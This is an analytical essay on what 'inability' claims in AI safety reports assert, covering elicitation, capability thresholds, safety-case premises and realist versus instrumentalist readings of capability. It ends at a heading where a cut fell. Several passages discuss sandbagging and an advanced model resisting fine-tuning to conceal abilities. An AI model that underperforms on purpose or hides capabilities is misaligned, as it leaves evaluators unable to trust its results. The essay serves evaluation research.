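# What realism about AI capabilities means for safety thresholds and inability claims

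## Two ways to read the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

When companies release large AI models, they publish safety reports in which they often state that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a hospital's computer network or make a nerve agent. This can mean that the model lacks the ability and that the tests detected its absence. It can also be a summary of the tests, meaning that the model failed certain tasks under certain conditions. The difference matters because developers and regulators base safety measures on what a model can do, so developers may release a model with fewer safeguards if they report that it "cannot" do the dangerous thing.

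Published reports word their claims both ways. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says outside testing "shows" that the model's ability to run a cyberattack from start to finish remains below a human professional's. This is a claim about the model, with the tests as evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 is more guarded. It reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", which would stay true if the model had the ability and nobody had found it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was more cautious still after an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. According to the institute's findings, reprinted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Claude Opus 5 captured three of the five flags that mark progress on its best attempts, and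 the institute drew "no strong conclusion" about what the model could do against such systems on its own.

### Tests, thresholds and inability claims

A capability is what a model can do, and the question here is whether that is anything more than a summary of how the model behaves in tests. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides such tests into parts, including the task, the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the computing budget and the measure of success. These parts, any further training and the number of attempts make up the protocol, meaning everything that specifies a test.

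The institute tested Claude Opus 5 in a simulated company network, giving it a starting point, an objective and 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The model reached the objective in eight of ten attempts. It never did so on a similar network with some basic defences added, but its best attempt got to step 22 of 23. Although the model never solved this second network, the institute counted the result as further evidence that models can get through a small network with basic defences and nobody actively defending it. It also noted that a larger token budget would probably have improved the results.

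Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Sometimes very little effort changes a score. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 had to turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and it could earn up to 16 points for its progress. It averaged 9.62 in a single uninterrupted attempt. The average rose to 10.14 when the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped with budget left and without a complete attack. The gain was small, but it required no change to the model. Under-elicitation means that a model scored lower than it would have with better elicitation, and anyone reading a failed test has to consider whether that happened.

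*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on what it can do. Failing a task does not set an upper bound. As a result, current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for safety research.

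Companies still have to make decisions based on such tests. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, the levels at which a safety framework or a law requires additional measures. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework covering advanced cyber threats that specifies when a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches the main thresholds.

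Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, and treats Claude Opus 5 as though it does. It therefore uses classifiers to screen conversations as they happen, controls who may bypass them, pays outsiders who find weaknesses, and secures the model itself against theft. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach the higher threshold.

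That last conclusion is an inability claim, which offers a model's inability to do something dangerous as a reason to regard it as safe. Such claims appeal to developers because, if the model cannot help to design a new pathogen, nobody has to prove that its safeguards would hold against a determined user who wanted it to. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) found that developers relied primarily on such arguments, which combine test results with several assumptions about what those results represent. These assumptions need care even for a weak model. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that it is difficult to rule out that later additions, such as better software around a model, will make it dangerous, and asks developers to show a large margin of safety.

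Inability claims also go out of date as models improve. Anthropic used to report a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, reasoning that any model failing them lacked the abilities needed to speed up AI research meaningfully. Claude Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on these tests for its decisions about that risk. It still holds that the model does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them.

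### What a thermometer measures

The two interpretations of "cannot" belong to an older dispute about measurement, which is easiest to see with temperature. A mercury thermometer, an alcohol thermometer and an electrical one placed in the same bath will give nearly the same reading. A realist explains this by saying that the water has a temperature, whether or not anyone measures it, and that this temperature causes all three readings. An instrumentalist treats "temperature" as a tool for summarising the readings so far and predicting other observations, such as what a fourth thermometer will show or whether a lump of wax will melt. On this view, the term can be useful without referring to anything beyond those observations.

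Realists and instrumentalists disagree about what to conclude when two instruments give different readings. If someone marks the same two fixed points on the mercury and the alcohol thermometer and divides the space between those points evenly, the readings in between will differ slightly because the liquids expand differently. A realist will ask which thermometer is closer to the true temperature. A strict instrumentalist may reply that each procedure defines its own quantity, and that physicists can choose the more convenient one. Physicists eventually developed an account of heat that does not depend on any particular thermometer, which helped the realist answer the question. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) observes that practically all useful safety assessments are based on behaviour, because researchers do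 not yet understand the insides of models well enough to evaluate them rigorously.

Realism about AI capabilities is the view that a capability is a property a model has whether or not anyone tests it, and that this property helps explain test results. Instrumentalism treats capability terms as tools for summarising and predicting behaviour. Both views have stronger and weaker versions.

Operationalism, the strictest form of instrumentalism, holds that the testing procedure defines the capability. On this view, an evaluator who doubles the token budget is measuring a different capability. Other instrumentalists use the same term for a capability across many protocols as long as doing so yields good predictions.

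Dispositional realism holds that there are facts about what a model would do under conditions nobody has tested, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On this view, a model's success at a hundred hacking tasks could rest on a hundred unrelated tricks rather than a single internal cause.

Causal realism is the stronger view that one inner state of the model causes its successes across different tests. If so, a researcher who understood the model's internals well enough might show that the state is missing without running the dangerous test.

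The statistics that evaluators use will not settle which reading is correct. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities as latent variables, which researchers cannot observe directly but infer from patterns of scores to predict performance on new tasks. An instrumentalist can use the same equations and make the same predictions as a realist, even though this description sounds realist. Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar case. People who do well on one sort of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor that captures this pattern is called *g*. Some psychologists think *g* is a real mental capacity, while others think it is a useful construct that may correspond to nothing in nature (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, 2025).

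### Ability, tendency and product

Safety reports contain evidence on three separate questions: whether a model can do something, whether it tends to do it, and whether the product on sale lets it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* offers a rough definition of ability, under which a model can do X if it would usually succeed at X when it tried, unless background conditions got in the way. A model may have an ability without the tendency, or propensity, to use it. For example, it may know how to explain the making of a bioweapon but decline to. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) remarks that the vast majority of humans have many of the abilities that evaluators call dangerous, and that norms and incentives keep most of them from using those abilities to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that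 general capability is largely decoupled from safe behaviour.

Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns shows how far apart the answers can lie for one model. The task was to run a campaign of several weeks on simulated social media, either to depress turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions between groups. Anthropic gave it to a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5, a version with reduced training against harmful requests, and the variant earned median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 at the hardest level. The fully trained model refused to take part. A tester with access to that version alone would have collected a page of refusals, and could easily have written them up as an inability. (Anthropic's own assessment was that a real campaign would still need a good deal of human direction.)

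Refusal is also measured as a rate. When Anthropic sent the finished model 61 malicious requests in its coding tool, ten times each, the model refused 89% of the time. The company ran that test without the extra safeguards that may surround the model in use, and whether the product will help with a dangerous task depends on those safeguards. For cybersecurity, a monitor checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a second model, which can help to block them. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks removed. Two customers may therefore get different results from the same model, even though its abilities and tendencies haven't changed.

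The questions are easy to confuse because the usual test of ability depends on whether the model tries. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a tendency, but it looks exactly like an inability in the scores. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instance of sandbagging in Claude Opus 5. Even so, the phrase "if it tried" extends the definition beyond recorded behavior to conditions that a given test may not have met.

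### Opposite conclusions from the same results

Oldenburg and colleagues think researchers can't leave questions about the nature of intelligence to philosophers, because views on those questions shape what researchers take a test result to show. They contrast "realists", who see intelligence as a single universal capacity, with "pluralists", who see many capacities tied to particular contexts. Their realism is broader than the one defined above, because it combines the claim that intelligence is real with the claim that it is one thing. They acknowledge that the two claims can be separated. Somebody may well believe that skill at hacking and skill at chemistry are both real properties of a model and have little to do with each other.

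Their best case is the sudden appearance of abilities such as arithmetic in larger models. Realists see this as a new capability, while pluralists suspect it is an effect of the scoring. Suppose a test asks for five-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will answer about 3% of the questions correctly. At 80% per digit it gets about 33%, and at 95% about 77%. Accuracy per digit has improved steadily, but the test makes it look as though the model suddenly learned arithmetic. Anyone can test part of this disagreement by rescoring the old answers digit by digit. But pluralists also doubt that a model which produces correct sums is doing the same thing as a person who calculates, and rescoring cannot resolve that.

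Realists and pluralists explain AI failures differently, which affects how long a developer might trust an inability claim. When GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did badly at long-term planning, realists saw missing components that more engineering would supply, and pluralists saw a basic mismatch between statistical pattern matching and human thought. Given the same test results, a developer persuaded by the realists would expect the claim "cannot plan an attack" to go out of date soon, while one persuaded by the pluralists might trust it for longer. Another of the paper's examples is less clear-cut, because it illustrates opposite readings of the steady gains from larger models by comparing a 2023 study of GPT-4 with a 2021 essay, whose author could not have seen GPT-4's results.

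For safety reports, the dispute comes down to two questions. First, if instrumentalism is right, "the model cannot do X" records failures under a stated protocol and perhaps predicts some more. What can a company then infer about an attacker who will use a different protocol? Second, does worrying about under-elicitation commit evaluators to realism? Evaluators who worry about it seem to assume, as a realist would, that the model has a full ability which the test failed to bring out. But an instrumentalist can also say that a thermometer taken out of the bath too early reads low, meaning only that it would have shown a higher number if left in. Doubt about elicitation may likewise mean only that the model would have scored higher if tested differently.

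## What an inability claim asserts, part by part

A developer who wants to conclude from failed tests that a model cannot cause some harm has to argue for much more than the failures. *Safety Cases* breaks the standard argument into six premises:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has identified ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
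2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run, and a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at these tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has at them.
5. The system will remain unable to do them throughout its deployment, even if it learns or people modify it.
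6. The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the system are.

Together these are supposed to show that the system would be harmless even if its developer published the weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model) and removed every restriction. The failures after fine-tuning are the only part that testers observe directly. They can also list the plans they thought of and the tasks they designed, but either list may be incomplete.

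### Where the argument goes beyond the tests

In the paper's bioweapon example, terrorists ask a chatbot for detailed instructions. The proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. Testers can observe that a model scores 45%, but they would have to infer that it would be useless to terrorists, who may be stuck on a single step that the model can explain. Expert opinion can make this inference more plausible, but nobody is going to test it by having someone build the weapon.

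The fine-tuning premises deal with hidden ability. A model may fail a test only because of poor elicitation or sandbagging, so testers can do the tasks themselves and train the model on their solutions. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the tasks, at least by the methods in those solutions. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is weaker evidence, because a model that never succeeds during training has nothing to learn from.

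But a failed training run does not show that a better one would also have failed. The testers may have had too few examples, or the training process may have gone wrong. The model may be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations left out. An advanced model might also resist the training to conceal what it can do. The paper concedes that researchers do not yet understand when fine-tuning reveals an ability.

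The premises about deployment and rival attackers depend on future events and other people's actions, so no test of the model can settle them. A model that knows too little to help with a biological weapon might work out the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, if it keeps learning after release. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model on whatever they like. Developers can keep testing a released model, but this helps little unless they can also withdraw it.

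A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it work through a task) for every job, so it has to argue that its results come close enough to what likely attackers could achieve, given their money and motivation.

*Safety Cases* rates this kind of argument as practical and potentially strong, but predicts that it will stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

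### A claim tree for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The paper's safety case is a tree whose top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The claims below it get narrower until evidence can support them directly.

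One branch concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. The next level down has two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set tests whether it can find flaws and the other whether it can exploit them. The bottom level has the scores and evidence that the testers made a proper effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

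Developers need to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with these, the template treats more demanding attacks as unlikely to be a serious concern. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what is difficult for people is also difficult for models.

Wherever the tree splits a claim into parts, someone must vouch that the parts cover everything. Goemans and colleagues leave three of these assurances "unsupported by evidence". One is harmless, because every attack is either conventional or novel by definition. The other two are more substantial. They are that evaluators have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that sandbagging and ordinary lack of effort by testers are the only important causes of under-elicitation. Both are claims that nothing important has been left out, which is hard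 to support with any number of test results.

Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release and take the system offline if necessary. The argument about the model's capabilities therefore becomes partly a promise about what the company will do. Goemans and colleagues list the company's commercial reasons for not shutting down its product as a defeater, their term for a doubt that could undermine a claim. Another defeater is that a hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws, and so better training data than the testers.

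The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the inability argument as the one evaluators make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The institute considers the argument good enough for weak systems, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach a threshold. Suppose a score of 60% would indicate danger, and better elicitation might add 15 points. A model that scores 10% would still be well below the threshold with better elicitation, but one that scores 50% might cross it. The institute also worries that the tests may not represent the real risk, the threshold may be set at the wrong level, and the model may be sandbagging.

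For more capable systems, the institute expects developers to rely on safeguards as well, but still to claim some inability, such as that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that adds control measures to an inability argument from Google DeepMind. Many of the defeaters it lists would invalidate an inability argument that stood alone, and it argues that there is a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether.

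### One claim with the blanks filled in

Suppose a developer writes, "Model M cannot break into a company's network." This sentence leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

"Model M" could mean the chatbot that customers use, with all its filters, or the bare model inside a program that lets it run commands. If the testers removed M's refusal training and gave it a command line and a web browser, the developer's claim covers that version of M with those tools, but not the same model with a good vulnerability scanner added.

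The testers used 20 small, undefended simulated networks, so the claim has to say "a small, undefended network like these" instead of "a company's network". A real company may have defenders, which makes an attack harder. But it may also have left a password on a public web page, which makes an attack easier, and perhaps none of the 20 networks had that weakness.

M worked alone in the tests, but an attacker can work with it. If the developer means that a data analyst with no security training could not break in using M, the claim doesn't cover what a professional could do, perhaps by helping M past the two steps where it always got stuck.

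The analyst's budget matters too. Goemans and colleagues assume that a technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks, and that the best-funded states have between $10 million and $1 billion and several years. If each attempt costs $50, an analyst with the non-expert's budget can make up to 20 attempts, and one of those states can make at least 200,000.

So it matters what success rate counts as "cannot". Suppose M succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The analyst's chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Someone with $10,000 could make 200 attempts and would have an 87% chance. The analyst's chance would be below 5% only if M succeeded less than about once in 390 attempts, and 20 failures in a test are far too few to show that.

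Finally, the claim needs an end date, because somebody may publish better scaffolding next month. A complete claim might read: "For the next six months, a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, using this version of M with these tools, has less than a 5% chance of breaking into a small, undefended network like the 20 in the test."

This claim is much less impressive than "cannot", but a critic can dispute each part of it. A realist can read it as a description of what M would do under those conditions, and an instrumentalist can read it as a prediction. Either way, it goes beyond the tests, which did not involve an analyst or cover the next six months.

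### Refusal is not inability

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and develops reusable templates for safety cases. One template, the "intrinsic argument", includes the example claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". The support given for this claim is that safety training makes the system refuse forbidden requests across the tested scenarios.

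The refusals do not support the claim, because a model that refuses a forbidden request may still be able to carry it out, as with Claude Opus 5 and the influence campaign. The claim is also supposed to hold however anyone modifies the system, and training away the refusals is an obvious modification.

*Safety Cases* uses the analogy of a diamond and a potential robber. If the robber is an infant who can't walk, the diamond is safe because the robber is unable to steal it. If the robber is an adult who doesn't steal, the diamond is safe for as long as the adult stays honest. A model's refusals are evidence of this second kind of safety, which the paper calls trustworthiness. Someone may still persuade the adult to steal, much as users "jailbreak" a model with prompts that get past its training to refuse.

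Lee and colleagues distinguish refusals that come from the model's own training from those that an external filter imposes, and count only the former as intrinsic. This distinction concerns where the refusal comes from, and perhaps how hard it would be to remove, but not whether the model has the ability. They could reply that a refusal nobody can remove is as good as an inability, which may be right for practical purposes, but the developer would then have to show that people had tried hard to remove it and failed. Lee and colleagues call for red-team testing of such arguments, though their example mentions only refusals in tested scenarios.

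An operationalist, like a realist, can distinguish a model that refuses from one that doesn't know the answer. If a test asks the finished product for help and scores the answer, both models will get zero, and a strict operationalist would call them equally incapable by that test. But an operationalist can run a second test after training away the refusals, and only the model that had been refusing will improve.

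Developers can also avoid teaching a model dangerous skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness at cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. This is closer to the infant's kind of safety, though further training could supply the missing skills.

### Attempts to put a number on confidence

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that developers might assign probabilities instead. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of the cyber argument. They chose the part about novel attacks, so their figures concern monitoring rather than test results.

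The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. That allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the system down. Each step needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant. The claim also assumes that the steps follow one another without delay, which makes seven components in total.

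If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues worked through only a fragment of a much larger argument. They gave its three steps illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%, and doubts about the assumptions reduced the total to about 20%. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of all the doubts from 100%. This produced a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% overall with equal confidence in all seven components, each would need about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

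They found such numbers hard to justify. Nobody can measure to within a percentage point how likely a company is to shut down its product in a day. The steps may also not be independent, because they could all depend on the same team and budget. A more thorough argument also scores lower, since every extra claim with any doubt attached reduces the total. Assessors can correct for this by hand, but the corrections are subjective. The method's designers recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an argument needs more work.

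Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. A forecaster who is right on 19 of every 20 days for which she predicts sun can reasonably claim 95% confidence in her next prediction of sun. It is hard to see what similar record could justify a level of confidence in an inability claim about a new model.

A second piece of evidence can increase confidence in a claim, especially if that evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. But it has to be different enough from the first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that two claims in the case it reviews rest on the same method of testing by proxy. If the method misses an ability, that may undermine both claims.

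### What companies publish

Companies often leave the argument incomplete in their reports. Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety, especially for biological and cyber threats.

OpenAI's model o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, and scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it reached this conclusion or which results would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities, and published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.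 Stein-Perlman accepted that DeepMind's cyber results looked low enough to support its conclusion, though DeepMind had not published its thresholds for either biology or cyber. Both companies reported scores but left out most of the reasoning that connects a proxy task to the danger.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had noted the scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman replied that it should explain why.

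Nobody replied on the companies' behalf in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model may do well on them and still be of limited use in real life. Whether or not that is right, it is the sort of explanation Stein-Perlman wanted from the companies.

Low scores also need explaining. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that readers may be unable to tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability, because testers elicited it poorly, or because testers didn't try hard enough to get around its safeguards.

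Some reports from 2026 explain more, as Anthropic's did when the company stopped relying on its "rule-out" tests for AI research. But Anthropic still argues by comparing models, which Stein-Perlman had criticised. In 2025 Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Since it thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, the comparison did little to show that Sonnet 4 lacked them.

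In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concludes that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument holds only if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold, and any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. The card for Claude Opus 5 makes a looser comparison, saying that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. A model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

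Outsiders can check some of these conclusions. METR's website, which includes *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments and evaluation reports on two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September), produced in partnership with their developers. These checks depend partly on what companies let outsiders say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitments to share evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic the highest. All 12 scored zero on committing to let external evaluators report independently and without suppression.

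## Capabilities as real dispositions of a model

If saying that a model "cannot" do something describes the model rather than its test results, realists have to say what a capability is and how a test could measure one. Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models, because they can't directly observe intelligence or extraversion either.

### A test needs something to measure

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that a device can fail either condition. People may be confident that a trait exists but unsure whether it causes the changes in the device's readings. The trait may also not exist, in which case no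 device can measure it.

By Borsboom and colleagues' rule, a hacking test is valid only if hacking ability is a real property of models and models score higher because they have more of it. Correlation between scores and ability is not enough, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. A history quiz might rank models in much the same order as a hacking test, but it would not measure hacking, since a model that improved at hacking alone would score no higher on it. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

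When every model has scored zero on a test, nobody has seen its score vary with capability. The tasks may be too hard for all the models, or a fault such as a missing file may make them impossible for anyone. A developer who wants to use the zeros as evidence of inability should at least show that a human expert can finish the tasks.

Psychologists have often avoided talking about causes in this way. Eronen, who writes on measurement in psychology, attributes this largely to logical positivism, a movement whose followers wanted science to stay close to what people can observe. A rival account defines validity by how scores fit into a network of expected relations, without any claim about what causes the scores.

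### A curve in place of a score

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) argues that capabilities are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A model is good at mathematics if it would probably answer difficult questions correctly when asked, even if nobody ever asks them.

A disposition can be written as p(v | π, θ), the probability that a given system will behave in a certain way in a given situation. Here v is the behaviour, such as giving the right answer, π stands for the features of the situation that affect how likely the behaviour is, and θ stands for the properties of the system that combine with those features. Evaluators measure the disposition by keeping the system fixed, varying the situation and recording how the probability changes.

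For arithmetic, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying a sum requires. Plotting performance against one of these features gives a curve, and plotting it against several gives a surface. An average score doesn't show how performance changes with these features. On a test with ten short sums and ten long ones, a model that gets all the short ones and none of the long ones right scores 50%, and so does a model that gets half of each right. Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight objects in it, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and reporting 62.5% because five of them react.

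The same expression also covers a model's tendencies, or propensities. A curve showing that an attack becomes less likely as it requires more steps describes a capability, while one showing that it becomes less likely when the prompt suggests somebody is watching describes a propensity.

On this account, a disposition must have a causal basis and not just be a statistical pattern, meaning that properties of the system and of the situation together produce the behaviour. Evaluators don't need to know the mechanism. They can find how long a sum has to be before a model starts getting it wrong without knowing why, much as people could tell which glasses were fragile before anyone understood their structure. The account also requires that dispositions come in degrees, and that evaluators can meaningfully compare two systems that never took the same test.

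This is stronger than dispositional realism, which requires only that there are facts about what the model would do. It is weaker than causal realism because θ may be a long list of separate skills instead of one inner state.

This account also lets realists answer the objection that citing a capability explains nothing. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, and "the model solved the sum because it has the capability to solve sums" seems just as circular. Voudouris and colleagues can reply that θ and the particular sum caused the answer, and that the capability is the wider pattern to which the answer belongs. This explains the answer only if someone can eventually say something informative about θ.

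Many evaluators already use statistical models that look similar. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a system's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Voudouris and colleagues object that evaluators usually derive both numbers from the same table of passes and failures. A task then counts as difficult because systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it passed tasks that others failed, so neither number explains what makes a task hard. Adding new systems to the table can also change the numbers for the old ones, although a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were tested. This second objection is strongest when the Rasch model fits poorly, because if it fits well, new systems should do little more than move the zero point of the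 scale. Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to define difficulty before the test, using features of the tasks that anyone can measure.

### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Evaluators might use a curve to estimate what a model would do on tasks that are too dangerous to run. Voudouris and colleagues propose testing the model on harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous ones, then extending the curve. Engineers do something similar when they estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails.

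Suppose an attack's difficulty depends only on its number of steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It should finish a five-step task 59% of the time and a ten-step task 35%. If evaluators see those rates on harmless tasks, they can predict a success rate of about 12% for a twenty-step attack that they would rather not run.

The prediction could be badly wrong in either direction. The fifteenth step of the real attack may need knowledge that the model lacks and that none of the harmless tasks required. Or the longer task may give the model more chances to correct its mistakes, so that it succeeds much more often than 12% of the time. The results on tasks of up to ten steps would look the same whether the prediction was too high, too low or correct.

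Voudouris and colleagues admit that the main scientific difficulty is finding features shared by the safe and dangerous tasks, and that no mature theory yet says which features matter for AI. Safety cases that use proxy tasks also assume that the tasks share such features. A curve at least lets evaluators partly test this assumption, because they can use the curve to predict results on harder harmless tasks before running them. If those predictions fail, evaluators should not trust the curve for the dangerous task.

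### What counts as being able

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, approach the problem through the word "able", starting from an old idea in philosophy. As Kittle (2023) recounts in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that a person can do something if she would do it if she chose to. Later philosophers replaced "chose" with "tried", partly because people do many things without first choosing to.

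Harding and Sharadin say that evaluators must first decide which questions to ask and what counts as success. They then count a model as able to do the task if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software selects words from the model's output. They call being directed at the task "trying", but they don't claim that models have intentions.

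A model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is directed at the task. It is unable only if no such conditions exist. One good prompt can establish an ability, but an inability claim also covers all the prompts, tools and settings that nobody tried.

In Harding and Sharadin's own procedure, evaluators test a model under only "several" sets of conditions and conclude that it is unable if none work. That is a reasonable way to reach a decision, but the conclusion covers far more conditions than the evaluators tested. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to add just ten tokens to a prompt. Most are gibberish, but no evaluator can check that all the rest are useless.

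Developers can make an inability claim easier to support by limiting it to one deployment. Customers who use a chatbot through a website can change the prompt, but the company controls the other conditions. A claim about what those customers can't get the model to do still has to cover many prompts, but it doesn't have to cover what a thief could do with the model's weights.

In elementary logic, "if the model tries, it succeeds" is true whenever the model doesn't try. A model that refused every request would therefore meet the definition of being able to do every task. Harding and Sharadin avoid this by discarding answers that aren't attempts and measuring the success rate among the rest. They also warn against drawing conclusions when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

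### How to tell whether a model is adding

Harding and Sharadin illustrate "trying" with a model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, which looks like addition. The same answer would be correct only by coincidence if the prompt had told the model to output 57 whatever the question was, or if it had told the model to pick a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happened to pick 57.

Their test is to change the question in ways that should matter and ways that shouldn't. Changing 23 to 24 should change an adding model's answer to 58, but the model instructed to output 57 will still output 57. Rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave an adding model's answer at 57, whereas the model that picks at random will probably give a different number. An output counts as directed at addition if it changes with the numbers and stays the same when only the wording changes.

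A model can pass this test and still get the sum wrong. If it answers 58 to the original question, 59 when 23 becomes 24, and 58 again when only the wording changes, then it seems to be trying to add and failing. One could also describe it as adding correctly and then adding one. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle which description is best. They also note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the wording matters. In such cases, researchers may have to look inside the model.

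The test prevents evaluators from setting up conditions that make success trivial. Without it, every model that can repeat text would count as able to do anything, because a prompt can always contain the answer.

### A model that refuses

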